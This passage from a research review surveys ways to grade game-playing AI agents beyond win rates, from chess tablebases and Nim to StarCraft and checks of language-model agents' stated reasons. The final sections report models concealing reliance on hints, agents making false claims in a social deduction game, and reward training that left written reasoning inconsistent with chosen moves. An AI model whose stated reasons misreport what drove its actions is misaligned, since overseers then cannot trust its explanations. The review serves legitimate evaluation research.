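| Kangaroo: no monkeys or falling coconuts | 13,525 | 0 | 460 | 2,431 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: a different maze | 7,225 | 357 | 997 | 674 |

The rules of Boxing don't depend on colour, so the right punch is the same before and after the change. PPO's collapse shows that its play depended on something irrelevant. Even here, a tester has to check what the agent receives as input. PPO received the screen in greyscale, where two colours that a person can easily tell apart may look almost the same. If the change made the boxer hard to see, the failure would be one of perception more than of reasoning.

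Freeway is a more convincing case of missing common sense. With the cars standing still, the chicken can walk through the gaps, and people doubled their score. DQN, C51 and i-DQN, which had scored 27 to 33 in the original game, scored zero. IMPALA's score rose from 33 to 35.

In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who has to reach her child and also earns points by punching monkeys. Removing the monkeys makes the journey safe but takes away a source of points. The agents then scored nearly zero, which suggests that they had learned to fight monkeys and not to rescue the child. This is evidence of what the agents were trying to do, but not of a reasoning error, because fighting monkeys was a good way to earn points in the original game.

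The new maze in Ms. Pac-Man is a new task, and a route that was right in the old maze may lead into a wall. People also did worse, but PPO's performance fell much more. This is evidence that PPO had learned one maze instead of a general way to play, but it doesn't show that any of its predictions or evaluations in the old maze were wrong.

The objection is weakest against the checks on Leela. The rules of chess guarantee that a position and its mirror image have the same value, so two different estimates prove that at least one is wrong, even if the program has never seen either position and its training can help explain the error. The checks that use forced and recommended moves are stronger in one respect, because the positions came from real games and the next positions could actually follow from them.

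The Pong shortcut falls somewhere in between. Against the original opponent, the position of the opponent's paddle shows roughly where the ball is, so an agent can soundly rely on it. The inference becomes false only when the opponent changes. Blüml and colleagues describe such agents as choosing the right actions for the wrong reasons, but in the original game the reason was narrow rather than wrong.

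## Scoring of single decisions and of play during the game

The consistency checks on Leela could prove that one of two estimates was wrong, but usually not which one. In a few games, and near the end of some others, a computer can work out perfect play. A tester can then grade every decision an agent makes in those positions, even in games it wins. Nobody can do this for real-time strategy games, so researchers measure spending, army size and scouting during play, which are less reliable signs of an error.

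### Chess endgames

A *tablebase* is a complete table of perfect play for chess positions with few pieces left. Programs often compute these tables backwards from the end of the game, as *Learning to Play* (2026) explains. A position is a win for the player to move if at least one move leaves the opponent in a lost position, and a loss if every move leaves the opponent in a won position. The program starts from the checkmates and applies these two rules until it finds no more wins or losses. The remaining positions are draws. Tablebases cover every position with up to seven pieces, including the kings.

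Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, used tablebases to grade Leela Chess Zero on 20.7 million positions with three or four pieces and at least one move that would change the result. They counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, so winning slowly was not a mistake. They tested a strong network and a very early one from the same training run. The table shows their counts summed over nine kinds of endgame.

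| Version of Leela | Mistakes | Share of positions |
|---|---|---|
| Early network alone | 2,062,448 | 10.0% |
| Early network with 400 simulations | 171,949 | 0.83% |
| Strong network alone | 47,586 | 0.23% |
| Strong network with 400 simulations | 714 | 0.003% |

The strong network with search made a mistake in about one position in 29,000. It made none in positions with three pieces, and well over half of its mistakes came in endgames where each side has a king and a pawn.

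Mistakes were more common in rarer kinds of position. Only 3.4 percent of queen-versus-rook positions are draws. The strong network alone chose a losing move in about 2 percent of these draws, but gave up the win in only about 0.15 percent of winning positions. This fits Lam and colleagues' explanation of the Tug of War agent's errors, which was that its transition model had seen few losing positions. The support is indirect because Haque and colleagues counted positions in the tablebase, not in Leela's training games.

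A tablebase can also reveal false evaluations behind correct moves. In one position, a queen move to g1 wins and one to a1 only draws. On Leela's scale from −1 to 1, the true values are 1 and 0, but the network gave 0.35 and 0.01. The order was right, so a short search was enough to find the win. In another position, a pawn move won and a king move drew, but the network valued the win at 0.11 and the draw at 0.15. Without search, the network still narrowly favored the pawn move. With up to 1,600 simulations, Leela used the false values and switched to the draw. It returned to the winning move for good at about 2,700, when the search was deep enough to confirm the win. Grading only the network's first choice would have missed the evaluation error because that choice was correct.

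Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, tested both engines on endgames, including a sample with five pieces. Without search, Leela's network gave up the win in 1.3 percent of winning positions and Stockfish's in 1.5 percent. Some of these mistakes look like common-sense errors. With a queen and a rook against a single pawn, Stockfish's network gave up the win in 2,388 of about 932,000 positions, and in 87 percent of those White was already attacking the pawn. A search of 400 nodes removed most of the mistakes in the four endgames where Sadmine and colleagues tried it, but they did not try it on the queen and rook endgame.

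Scoring moves one at a time can miss a failure that develops over many moves. In chess, a player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. A program could keep a winning position at every move but make no progress and draw, and this method would count all of its moves as correct. Haque and colleagues do not establish how often that would happen to Leela.

### Go endgames

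Late in a game of Go, the board often splits into small fights that no longer affect each other. A solver can analyse each fight separately and combine the results into perfect play for the whole board. In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) used such a solver to grade KataGo on 22 composed problems, in which White moves first and can win by half a point.

KataGo's strong network chose a winning move in 58 percent of these problems without search, and in 74 percent with a search of 100 visits. On 126 positions from perfect play of nine slightly modified problems, it chose a winning move in 94 percent without search and 98 percent with it. Those positions are easier, partly because many have four to ten winning moves, so a program can choose one by luck.

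Even at 98 percent accuracy per decision, errors add up over a whole game. A player with a 98.3 percent chance of keeping a win at each decision has only a 90 percent chance of keeping it through six. When KataGo played out these positions against the solver, with 500 visits per move, it kept the win in 90.8 percent of them.

A longer search sometimes made KataGo's choice worse. In one problem, it found a winning move with a short search but switched to a losing move with a longer one. Its estimates for the losing moves stayed high throughout. In another problem, only one move won, and KataGo put its chance of winning below 40 percent for every move, including that one. These are errors of evaluation that occurred without an opponent setting a trap. Husna and Müller suggest that the network hasn't learned the relative values of very similar moves. However, the problems are artificial and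 are decided by half a point, so they don't show how often KataGo makes such errors in ordinary games.

Game results had misled people about strong programs before. When researchers solved the board game Awari in 2002, they checked two leading programs that people had assumed to be almost perfect. According to Husna and Müller, one program had chosen a correct move only 82 percent of the time and the other only 87 percent.

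### Champions and experts at Nim

In Nim, two players take turns removing counters from heaps. A player may take any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter on the board wins. The player to move is losing exactly when

$$n_1\oplus n_2\oplus\cdots\oplus n_k=0$$

where the *n*'s are the heap sizes and ⊕ means adding in binary without carrying. In practice, a player splits each heap into different powers of two and checks whether every power appears an even number of times.

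In a position with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the two fives cancel out. The other heaps split into powers of two as 1, 2 + 1 and 8 + 1. The winning move is to take seven counters from the heap of 9, which leaves 2. Apart from the fives, the heaps are then 1, 2 + 1 and 2, so the powers 1 and 2 each appear twice.

Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, use Nim to distinguish two levels of skill. A *champion* gets the best possible result against any opponent from the normal starting position, while an *expert* finds the best move in every position that legal play can reach. In their example, Nim starts with one heap of two counters and a hundred heaps of one. The first player wins by taking both counters from the larger heap, after which every move can only remove one counter. A program can therefore become a champion by memorising one move, but to be an expert it has to tell whether the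 number of one-counter heaps is odd or even whenever the heap of two is still there.

A champion agent can misjudge positions that its own good play avoids, just as a Nash equilibrium allows blunders in positions that equilibrium play never reaches. A high win rate is even weaker evidence of sound judgment, because it covers only the opponents in the test.

Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim with five, six and seven heaps. The heaps started with 1, 3, 5 and so on, up to 13 counters in the seventh. They rated the program against its own earlier versions and checked its value network against the formula. The last column shows the score for calling every position a win for the player to move, which follows from the rules of Nim.

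| Heaps | Possible positions | Value network's accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "win" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | about 90% | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | over 60% | 92.5% |
| 7 | 645,120 | about 50% | 93.6% |

Most Nim positions are wins for the player to move, so an accuracy of 90 percent is less impressive than it sounds. With six or seven heaps, the network did much worse than it would have by always answering "win", assuming that the 10,000 positions sampled for each test were typical. With five heaps, it correctly rated some losing positions as losses, so it had learned something, but how much can't be determined from the accuracy figure.

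The program's Elo rating still rose during training in all three games, although it levelled off with seven heaps. Nim has no draws, so somebody wins every game even if both players are bad, and a new version can gain points just because its predecessors make slightly more mistakes. The seven-heap program was not a champion, and after more than four million simulations from the starting position it had still not settled on any of the three winning moves.

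The five-heap program looks much more like a champion that is not an expert. It gave 97.9 percent probability to the winning first move, taking the whole heap of nine. But if the first player wrongly takes two counters from the heap of seven, the second player faces the heaps in the worked example above. There, the program gave 97.4 percent probability to taking eight counters, which loses. Its value network correctly rated that move as bad, but the winning move had such a low probability that it received only about nine of the search's 4.2 million simulations, based on the reported percentages.

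Zhou and Riis blame neural networks' difficulty in learning parity (whether a number of items is odd or even). When they replaced the networks with lookup tables, the five-heap program chose the best move about twice as often, though its evaluations did not improve. The program also quickly mastered a version of Nim in which each player owns some of the heaps and parity doesn't matter. But that version is also easier in general, because the best move is always to take one counter, so the comparison supports their explanation without ruling out others.

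### Reactions to threats in StarCraft

Nobody can compute the best purchase in StarCraft, but a tester can check whether an agent responds to what it sees. Amos-Binks and Weber (2023), in *Risk Management*, studied two threats with well-known answers. A player needs anti-air units against flying units, which many ground units can't shoot, and detectors against cloaked, or invisible, units. They used 11,695 recorded games between 13 agents in a 2020 tournament for programs that play the original StarCraft, held with the AIIDE conference. They don't say which agents, if any, had learned by training, so the study is more useful here for its method than as evidence about learned agents.

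Amos-Binks and Weber measure an agent's reaction to a threat by comparing games in which the threat appeared with games in which it didn't, because an agent might build anti-air units at the same minute of every game, whatever its opponent does. In their simplified example, an agent goes from three anti-air units to five after seeing aircraft. In the game without aircraft, the number stays at one. The reaction is (5 − 3) − (1 − 1) = 2 units.

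For the real data, they recorded both players' units every 30 seconds and fitted a model of this form:

$$\ln(1+M)=\beta_1W+\beta_3L+\text{controls}$$

Here *M* is the total value of the units that counter the threat. *W* is 1 from the moment the agent first sees the threat. *L* is 1 only in the period just before that moment, and is included only in tests for anticipation. The controls account for the agent's total wealth, its faction, and what is usual for that agent, game and time.

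The estimated reaction β₁ was 4.13 for cloaked units and 0.30 for air units, both clearly above zero. The paper reports 4.13 as an increase of 413 percent, but a coefficient of 4.13 on a logarithm means multiplying by about 62. Even that figure can mislead, because the formula adds 1 to *M*, so an agent that goes from no detectors to detectors worth 61 points produces the same coefficient. A single building might be worth that much. A second statistical method gave 3.58 for cloaked units and 3.68 for air units. The agents reacted according to both methods, but the estimates of how strongly they reacted to air units differ widely.

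The evidence for anticipation is weaker. On average, agents already had more of the right units in the half-minute before they first saw a threat. But threats tended to appear at nearly the same time in every game, which makes anticipation hard to distinguish from a fixed schedule. The second method gave no usable estimate.

The most convincing result concerns one agent, McRave, which hardly reacted to air units until very late in the game. Its programmer confirmed that the 2020 version did not build defences against them early. McRave was still a capable agent and later became a regular finalist, so its results alone would not have revealed this gap. The gap was not necessarily a mistake, because ignoring a threat can be the best strategy, and Amos-Binks and Weber don't try to measure whether it was.

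### Six measures beside the win rate

*RTSGAMEBENCH* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) uses Beyond All Reason, a real-time strategy game with larger armies and maps than StarCraft II, to test language models that can read images. The game pauses while the model decides, so slow models are not at a disadvantage. Besides the win rate, the benchmark measures resources gathered, resources spent, army strength, unit quality, enemies destroyed and how much of the map the player can see. Each of these measures is the agent's share relative to the other players, where 0.5 is an even share.

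Kim and colleagues also built an agent that gives orders to groups of units, plans follow-up orders, revises its plans after important events and keeps a memory of the game. They then removed one part at a time and played 30 games with each version against a built-in opponent of medium difficulty. These are some of the results:

| Version | Win rate | Resources spent | Army strength | Unit quality | Enemies destroyed |
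|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete agent | 43% | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Without revising plans | 33% | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Without memory | 20% | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| Without group orders | 7% | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.30 |

Without memory, the agent had almost as strong an army but destroyed far fewer enemies, which suggests that memory mainly helped it use its army well. The difference in win rate is 13 wins against 6, so luck may explain part of it. Of these measures, the number of enemies destroyed follows the win rate most closely, as expected in a game that players win by destroying things.

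Agents with similar economies can have very different results, so ranking them by economy alone can give the wrong order. In duels against the weakest built-in opponent, Grok 4.6 matched or exceeded Gemini 3.7 Flash in resources, army strength and vision, but won 73 percent of its games while Gemini won all of them. Grok had weaker individual units and destroyed fewer enemies.

The extra measures are most useful when an agent rarely wins. In games of three players against four and in four-player free-for-alls, no model won more than 20 percent of the time, even against the weakest opponents. Every model's share of army strength fell to about 0.3, so the models evidently couldn't keep an army alive against several enemies. People using the same controls won all of these games at the lowest difficulty and 70 to 80 percent at the highest, so the task was feasible.

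Short scenarios showed further differences between the models. At medium difficulty, Grok met production targets in 83 percent of attempts and Gemini in 67 percent. When they had to defend several buildings against attacks from different directions, Grok succeeded in 13 percent and Gemini in 60 percent. Kim and colleagues suggest that Grok is at least as good as Gemini at running an economy but worse at handling its forces during a fight. This is a reasonable guess, but the scenarios also test other skills, so the results don't establish it.

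### Ten wins out of ten

An agent can win every match against one opponent and still manage its play poorly against others. *STRATA* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a team of language-model agents for the strategy game Red Alert. One agent sets the strategy, and two others handle production and combat. After each match, a fourth reviews the play and writes short pieces of advice for later matches, such as to build a small mixed group of infantry while keeping at least 500 in cash.

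Without this advice, the system won 3 of 10 matches against a built-in opponent called Normal AI. After 80 practice matches it had 16 pieces of advice, and with them it won 10 of 10. An improvement this large is unlikely to be due to chance. But the experiments used one map and one random seed, so some of the advice may suit only that setting.

Tian and colleagues then started from the same 16 pieces of advice and played ten matches against each of two other opponents. One, Rush AI, attacks early, and the other, Turtle AI, defends its base and develops slowly. The reviewing agent kept updating the advice after every match.

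| Opponent | Fault | Matches with the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Rush AI | Factories idle for long periods for lack of cash | 7 of 10 |
| Rush AI | Technology and light units compete for the same money | 6 of 10 |
| Turtle AI | Vehicles wait in a queue while infantry production stands idle | 7 of 10 |
| Turtle AI | Cash left unspent in the middle or late game | 7 of 10 |
| Turtle AI | Missed chances to expand the economy | 5 of 10 |
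| Turtle AI | No advanced or siege units late in the game | 4 of 10 |

These faults all occurred against opponents other than Normal AI, so they don't show that the system won its ten games against Normal AI despite such errors. Advice good enough to beat one opponent ten times in a row still allowed plenty of bad management against others. The paper doesn't report who won these matches, so the faults' effect on the results is unclear.

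Such counts also depend on what the tester treats as a fault. Unspent cash, for example, may be waste or savings for something expensive. The advice given to the system includes holding some cash back.

### When the scorer is wrong

In most chess and Go positions there is no tablebase or exact solver, so testers often use a strong program as the judge. The program rates the best move and the move the agent played, and the difference is the agent's loss:

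$$\text{loss}=V(\text{best move})-V(\text{move played})$$

Chess players usually give the value lost by a move in *centipawns*, or hundredths of the value of a pawn. This measures how bad a mistake is, which a count of mistakes can't do. But the value of a position, *V*, is itself an estimate that depends on how long the judge searches. Zhou and Riis list AlphaZero's estimates of White's chance of winning in one chess position as 65.7 percent after 64 nodes, 74.1 percent after 256, 67.9 percent after 65,536 and 73.5 percent after about four million. A judge that used different amounts of search before and after a move could therefore report a loss of several percentage points for a perfect move.

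An average loss can also hide wide variation. Sadmine and colleagues calculated the average loss for endgame positions in which one program chose correctly and the other didn't. It was −408 centipawns for Leela's mistakes (standard deviation 1,739) and 282 for Stockfish's (standard deviation 1,476). They conclude that Leela judges its mistaken positions more accurately, but the paper doesn't explain why one loss is negative. These averages add little, because the tablebase had already shown which moves were wrong.

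A judge that searches more is usually more accurate, but not always. Zhou and Riis describe a position from a game between Leela and Stockfish in which White could force checkmate in five moves, but Leela had not found the checkmate after searching more than a million nodes. In the Go problem where KataGo changed its choice of move, a tester who used KataGo's longest search as the judge would have marked the winning move as a mistake and the losing move as correct.

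## Checks of the reasons that language-model agents give

Grading an agent's moves doesn't show why it made them. Language-model agents often write down their reasons, which a tester can compare with the facts of the game. Researchers did this in three 2026 studies, using a social deduction game, chess and small games with hidden information. They found many false or contradictory statements, even from agents that usually won or chose good moves. But a written reason may not be what produced the move, so checking whether it is true doesn't prove how well the agent reasoned.

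### Accurate, consistent and faithful reasons

Suppose a chess agent writes that capturing a rook gives it a 90 percent chance of winning, more than any other move, and then captures the rook. The reason is accurate if the true chance is about 90 percent. It is consistent with the move because the agent played the move it had rated highest. It is also *faithful* if this comparison led the agent to choose the move. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that identifies every causally important factor and correctly describes how these factors guided the decision.

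The agent might instead have recognised the position from its training data and added the comparison because explanations of chess moves usually contain one. The reason it gave would then be accurate and consistent but not faithful.

Language models often give unfaithful reasons. In a common test, researchers add a misleading hint to a question. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a typical failure, in which the model changes its answer to match the hint, but its written reasoning barely changes and never mentions the hint. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained to reason by reinforcement learning acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20 percent of the time.

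*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews work finding that written reasoning is more likely to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. It also cites evidence that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. A game agent may therefore give faithful reasons for a difficult calculation but not for a routine move.

### False claims in a social deduction game

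In *QUACK*, Yuan, Song and colleagues (2026) built a game in which six agents move between ten rooms. Five are "Geese", crew members with tasks to complete. The sixth is a "Duck", who tries to kill them without being noticed. When an agent reports a body or calls an emergency meeting, the survivors speak in turn and then vote on whom to eject. The Geese win if they eject the Duck, finish their tasks or survive until time runs out. The Duck wins if only one Goose is left.

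Each agent sees only what happens in and around its own room, but the game software logs where every agent is at every moment. Yuan and colleagues used this log to check what the agents said in meetings. They tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 in all nine pairings of crew and Duck, with 30 games per pairing, or 270 in total.

The check has two stages. GPT-5.5 first splits each statement into separate claims in a fixed format. For example, "I was in Medbay at the start and then saw Bob in Storage" contains one claim about the speaker's location and one about a sighting. The other types are claims about what a player was doing, accusations, and defences of another player. Each claim includes the time it refers to.

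A program then checks the claims without using a language model. It converts the time in each claim into a range of moments in the log and looks up what happened then. A location claim is true if the player was in the claimed room during that period, and a sighting is true if the two players could have seen each other. The program can also label a claim as having the wrong room, being true only briefly or being unverifiable.

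Yuan and colleagues call a Goose's claim a *spatial hallucination* if it gives a false location or sighting. In one case, a Goose reported seeing Diana alive in Security and watching her leave for Weapons, although she was already dead. Unlike a Duck, a Goose normally has no good reason to invent such a sighting, so its false claim is probably a mistake.

Accusations need a different check, because a Goose can accuse the right player by luck. The program counts an accusation as unsupported if the accuser observed nothing relevant and no other player had already named the suspect in the same meeting.

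| Model playing the crew | Games won | False location and sighting claims | Unsupported accusations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74.4% | 11.5% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.1% | 17.3% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.1% | 16.4% | 12.1% |
| All three | 75.6% | 15.1% | 11.5% |

GPT-5.5 had the best results as crew, but in its 90 games in that role, about one in six of its checkable location and sighting claims was false, and about one in eight of its accusations had no support. The paper's abstract gives lower figures, 15.1 and 11.5 percent, which are averages for all three models over the 270 games, although the abstract attributes the first to "even the strongest agent".

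Across all nine pairings, the crews' win rates correlated only weakly, at about 0.16, with how often they made false spatial claims. GPT-5.5 won 93.3 percent of its games against a Claude Duck and made false spatial claims 19.1 percent of the time. Against another copy of itself, it won 76.7 percent of its games and made false claims 12.4 percent of the time.

Yuan and colleagues also tested the agents without the images they normally receive, leaving only the text summary. In games between copies of GPT-5.5, the share of false spatial claims rose from 12.4 to 17.4 percent, but the crew won 24 of 30 games instead of 23.

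More accurate claims also didn't make a crew better at catching the Duck. Claude's crews made the fewest false claims, but they ejected the Duck after only 58 percent of the meetings in which it had told a checkable lie, compared with 87 percent for GPT-5.5's crews. Only 1.3 percent of the Ducks' deceptive claims were close to the truth, and the rest flatly contradicted the log.

The exact error rates are uncertain, partly because they depend on how the claims are extracted. A person checked 200 of the extracted claims and agreed with the program on 199. But when Yuan and colleagues had Claude extract the claims from the same 30 games between copies of GPT-5.5, the share of false spatial claims rose from 12.4 to 21.4 percent. This increase was larger than the difference between any two models in the table. Claude extracted more claims per game, 72 instead of 60, and may have included more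 ambiguous ones. The share of unsupported accusations changed much less, from 10.9 to 9.5 percent.

An unsupported accusation can also be reasonable. One Goose said that it had seen nobody and that it suspected Bob most because of his route and the timing. Yuan and colleagues count this as unsupported, but comparing the other players' accounts is a sensible way to look for the Duck. They count repeating someone else's accusation as supported, even if the first accuser was guessing.

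These checks also can't show whether an agent's false claims influenced its own vote. Each agent makes its statements, then votes after hearing everyone else's. A Goose may wrongly say that it saw Diana alive and then vote for the Duck for a different reason, and Yuan and colleagues don't test how often this happens. A false claim can still do harm in this game, because the other agents hear it before they vote.

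### Better chess moves with worse explanations

Training can make an agent's explanations worse while improving its moves. Kim, Wang and colleagues showed this in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) with language models that analyse a chess position in writing and then choose a move. Most of their experiments used models with about eight billion parameters, such as Qwen3-8B.

The researchers first trained each model to write its analysis in a fixed format, using 10,000 examples based on the chess engine Stockfish. Each example covers three possible moves. For each move, it lists whether the move captures a piece, gives check or leads to checkmate, along with a likely continuation, an evaluation in pawns and a chance of winning. It ends with a recommendation of the move with the best chance. Because the format is fixed, a simple program can extract these claims without another language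 model.

Kim and colleagues then trained one version by reinforcement learning on the final move alone. The reward was a separate network's estimate of the chance of winning after that move, plus a small part for following the answer format. They did not reward the written analysis, so a good move received the same reward whether the analysis before it was true or false.

Another version also received rewards for its written claims, a method that Kim and colleagues call *verifiable process supervision*. Its total reward was

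$$R=R_{\text{form}}+R_{\text{acc}}+\lambda\sum_k w_k r_k$$

Here *R*_form rewards the correct answer format and *R*_acc rewards the quality of the final move. Each *r*ₖ is a score from 0 to 1 for one kind of claim, such as those about the chances of winning or the captures. The weights *w*ₖ add up to 1. The factor λ sets how much the written claims count, and was 1 in these experiments.

For a numerical claim, the score depends on its distance *d* from Stockfish's figure:

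$$r_k=\begin{cases}1 & d\le\delta_k\\[2pt] 1-\dfrac{d-\delta_k}{\Delta_k-\delta_k} & \delta_k<d\le\Delta_k\\[2pt] 0 & d>\Delta_k\end{cases}$$

For the chance of winning, δ is 0.1 percentage points and Δ is 10. If the model gives a figure of 85 percent and Stockfish gives 80, the distance is 5 points and the score is about 0.51. A figure of 91 percent would score zero. Another score rewards consistency, which means choosing the move that the model gave the highest chance of winning.

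The weights change during training so that the kinds of claim the model gets wrong most often count for more. The model soon learned to recognise checks, and their weight fell from 0.14 to the minimum of 0.05. The weight for predicting the continuation, the hardest task, rose to 0.24.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Best move chosen | Error in claimed chances of winning | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
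| Examples only | 0.212 | 0.310 | 0.961 |
| Examples, then rewards for the move | 0.534 | 0.452 | 0.721 |
| Examples, then rewards for the move and the claims | 0.536 | 0.218 | 0.978 |

When the model was rewarded only for its move, it chose the best move more than twice as often. But its claimed chances of winning became less accurate, and in 28 percent of positions the move it recommended no longer matched those claims. Rewarding the claims as well fixed both problems, and the moves were no worse, so the two models looked almost the same when judged by their moves alone.

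The same training had a larger effect on a second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Its consistency fell from 0.978 to 0.312 when only the move earned a reward, and rose to 0.985 when the claims did too. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in school mathematics, where training on the final answer alone improved the answers but made them less consistent with the working.

Some of the false claims were common-sense errors, such as misdescribing what a move captures, which anyone who knows the rules can see. After training on moves alone, Qwen3-8B's accuracy in describing captures fell from 40 to 22 percent, though its accuracy in recognizing checks rose from 65 to 94 percent. In one position, it chose the right move, which was checkmate, but named the wrong captured piece and said the move would force checkmate in ten moves.

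The error may have risen from 0.310 to 0.452 because the model left out some estimates of the chance of winning, rather than because it judged positions less accurately. Kim and colleagues counted each missing estimate as an error of 1.0, or 100 percentage points. If the estimates the model did write were as accurate as before, omitting about a fifth of all estimates would be enough to explain the rise. Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, had an average error of 1.0 after the same training, so it had probably stopped giving usable estimates altogether. It still chose the best move 55 percent of the time.

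Consistent figures can also be wrong. The most accurate version of Qwen3-8B was almost perfectly consistent, but its figures were off by an average of 22 percentage points. A model could become consistent by choosing a move first and then writing the highest figure next to it. It would get the same consistency reward as a model that chose the move because of the figure.

### Editing the reasons

A researcher can test whether the written analysis affects the move by changing the text and letting the model finish its answer. Kim and colleagues did this with two kinds of edit, one that changed which candidate move was given the highest chance of winning and one that replaced the recommended move with another candidate.

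| Edit | Final move changed after training on moves alone | Final move changed after training on moves and claims |
|---|---|---|
| Different order of the chances of winning | 41.5% | 93.6% |
| Different recommended move | 57.8% | 83.6% |

This is better evidence than a consistency score, because the edit changed only the text and the move usually changed with it. The written figures evidently had a strong influence on the final choice of the model trained on its claims. They influenced the model trained on moves alone much less, and it often wrote nearly the same figure for every move or left the figures out.

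*Faithfulness as Information Flow* treats this kind of dependence as one requirement for faithful reasoning. This dependence isn't enough on its own, because the edits don't show where the figures came from. The model may have chosen a move first and written figures to fit it, then followed the edited figures because it had been trained to pick the move with the highest figure. Kim and colleagues report how often the move changed, but not how often it changed to the move the edited text favoured.

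*Position* (2026), a paper on training language models to be self-consistent, describes a test in which the researcher changes the factor in the question that the model called decisive, then checks whether the model behaves as its reasoning implies. For example, if a chess agent says it moved a knight only because this attacked the queen, the researcher could move the queen out of reach and see whether the agent still moves the knight. This could expose an invented reason without editing the agent's text. But moving the queen also changes other things about the position, so the agent might have good new reasons to move the knight.

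### Beliefs about a hidden card

In games with hidden information, an agent can state its beliefs as probabilities, which a tester can compare with a calculated answer. In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) tested three language models of 12 to 14 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-14B, OLMo-2-13B and Mistral-Nemo) in this way. The models played two small poker games, Kuhn and Leduc, as well as Liar's Dice, the card game Goofspiel, and Dark Hex, a board game in which players can't see each other's pieces.

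At each decision, the model chose an action and then, in a separate request, gave probabilities for what its opponent might be hiding. The second request included the same information about the game but not the chosen action. Kingston and colleagues compared these probabilities with the *equilibrium posterior*, the correct probabilities if the opponent follows a particular equilibrium strategy. They calculated this strategy with CFR+, an algorithm that approximates an equilibrium very closely in games of this size.

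Kuhn poker is simple enough to work through by hand. The deck contains a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in one chip and receives one card. The first player can bet another chip, and the second player can then call by matching it, or fold and lose the chip they already put in. After a call, the higher card wins.

Suppose the second player has the queen and faces a bet. The opponent has either the jack or the king, and before the bet these were equally likely. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) lists the equilibrium strategies for the first player, who bets with the jack with some probability α, never bets with the queen, and bets with the king with probability 3α. Betting with the jack is a bluff. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the opponent has the king:

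$$\mu(\text{king})=\frac{\tfrac12\cdot 3\alpha}{\tfrac12\cdot\alpha+\tfrac12\cdot 3\alpha}=\frac34$$

The answer is the same for every α above zero. The distance between the player's stated belief *b̂* and the posterior μ is the *total variation distance*:

$$\text{TVD}(\hat b,\mu)=\frac12\sum_h|\hat b(h)-\mu(h)|$$

This distance is the amount of probability the player would have to move between possibilities to reach the correct belief. It ranges from 0 for identical beliefs to 1 for beliefs with no possibility in common. A player who still thinks the jack and the king are equally likely is at a distance of ½(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.25.

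A *best response* to a belief is any action with the highest expected value if that belief is true. Folding always loses one chip. Calling wins two chips against the jack and loses two against the king (counting the chip already paid), so if *k* is the probability of the king, the expected value of calling is 2(1 − *k*) − 2*k* = 2 − 4*k* chips.

| Stated probability of the king | Distance from the posterior | Value of calling | Value of folding | Best response |
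|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | −1 | Call |
| 75% | 0 | −1 | −1 | Either |
| 90% | 0.15 | −1.6 | −1 | Fold |

An agent that states 50 percent and folds has an inaccurate belief and acts against it. The move alone wouldn't suggest a problem, because folding is sound. In equilibrium, the second player folds the queen two-thirds of the time in this situation.

### How far the models acted on their beliefs

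The main results come from tests in which the models had no memory of earlier hands and always gave their most likely answer. Each model played four kinds of opponent, from one that always bets to one that follows the equilibrium strategy. Kingston and colleagues left out some pairings of game and opponent, all in Goofspiel and Dark Hex, because they couldn't interpret the stated beliefs.

| Average distance from the posterior | Qwen | OLMo | Mistral |
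|---|---|---|---|
| Stated belief | 0.250 | 0.283 | 0.288 |
| Equal probability for every possibility | 0.353 | 0.349 | 0.342 |
| Correct first belief, never updated | 0.175 | 0.180 | 0.167 |

The stated beliefs were more accurate than equal probabilities, but less accurate than a belief that starts out correct and never changes during the hand. The second comparison is demanding because the unchanging belief is correct by definition at a player's first decision. In the Kuhn example, the second player's first decision comes after the bet, so the unchanging belief would already give the king a probability of 75 percent.

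A fairer comparison uses only later decisions in each hand, when the player must account for the opponent's new actions. For these decisions, the models' distances rose to between 0.420 and 0.428, while those of the unchanging belief were between 0.417 and 0.491. Qwen did better than the unchanging belief, and the other two models did about as well as it did. The overall averages are lower largely because they include easy early decisions, such as stating that two unseen cards are equally likely before anyone has bet.

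To measure consistency, Kingston and colleagues calculated how much probability each model gave to best responses to its own stated belief. The results were 0.528 for Qwen, 0.390 for OLMo and 0.431 for Mistral. These scores need to be compared with chance, which varies by game. A random action is a best response half the time in Kuhn poker but only 12 percent of the time in Liar's Dice. Averaged over the same games, random actions would score 0.376 for Qwen, 0.361 for OLMo and 0.375 for Mistral.

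Even a score above chance can be a coincidence. In Kuhn poker, for example, OLMo always chose the same action when it had the same options, whichever card it held, so its action couldn't have followed from a belief that changed with its card. Kingston and colleagues therefore also looked separately at the combinations of game and opponent in which the model's action usually depended on what it saw. In those combinations, agreement between the models' choices and their stated beliefs was 0.19 above chance for Qwen, 0.17 above chance for Mistral and 0.04 below chance for OLMo. The figures for Mistral and OLMo come from only four combinations each.

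When Kingston and colleagues added a little randomness to the models' answers, the results for beliefs barely changed, with distances of 0.252 to 0.298. But OLMo stopped playing a fixed action in Kuhn poker, so that behaviour was partly a result of always taking the most likely answer. None of the models was a large or specialised reasoning model, so these results may not apply to such models.

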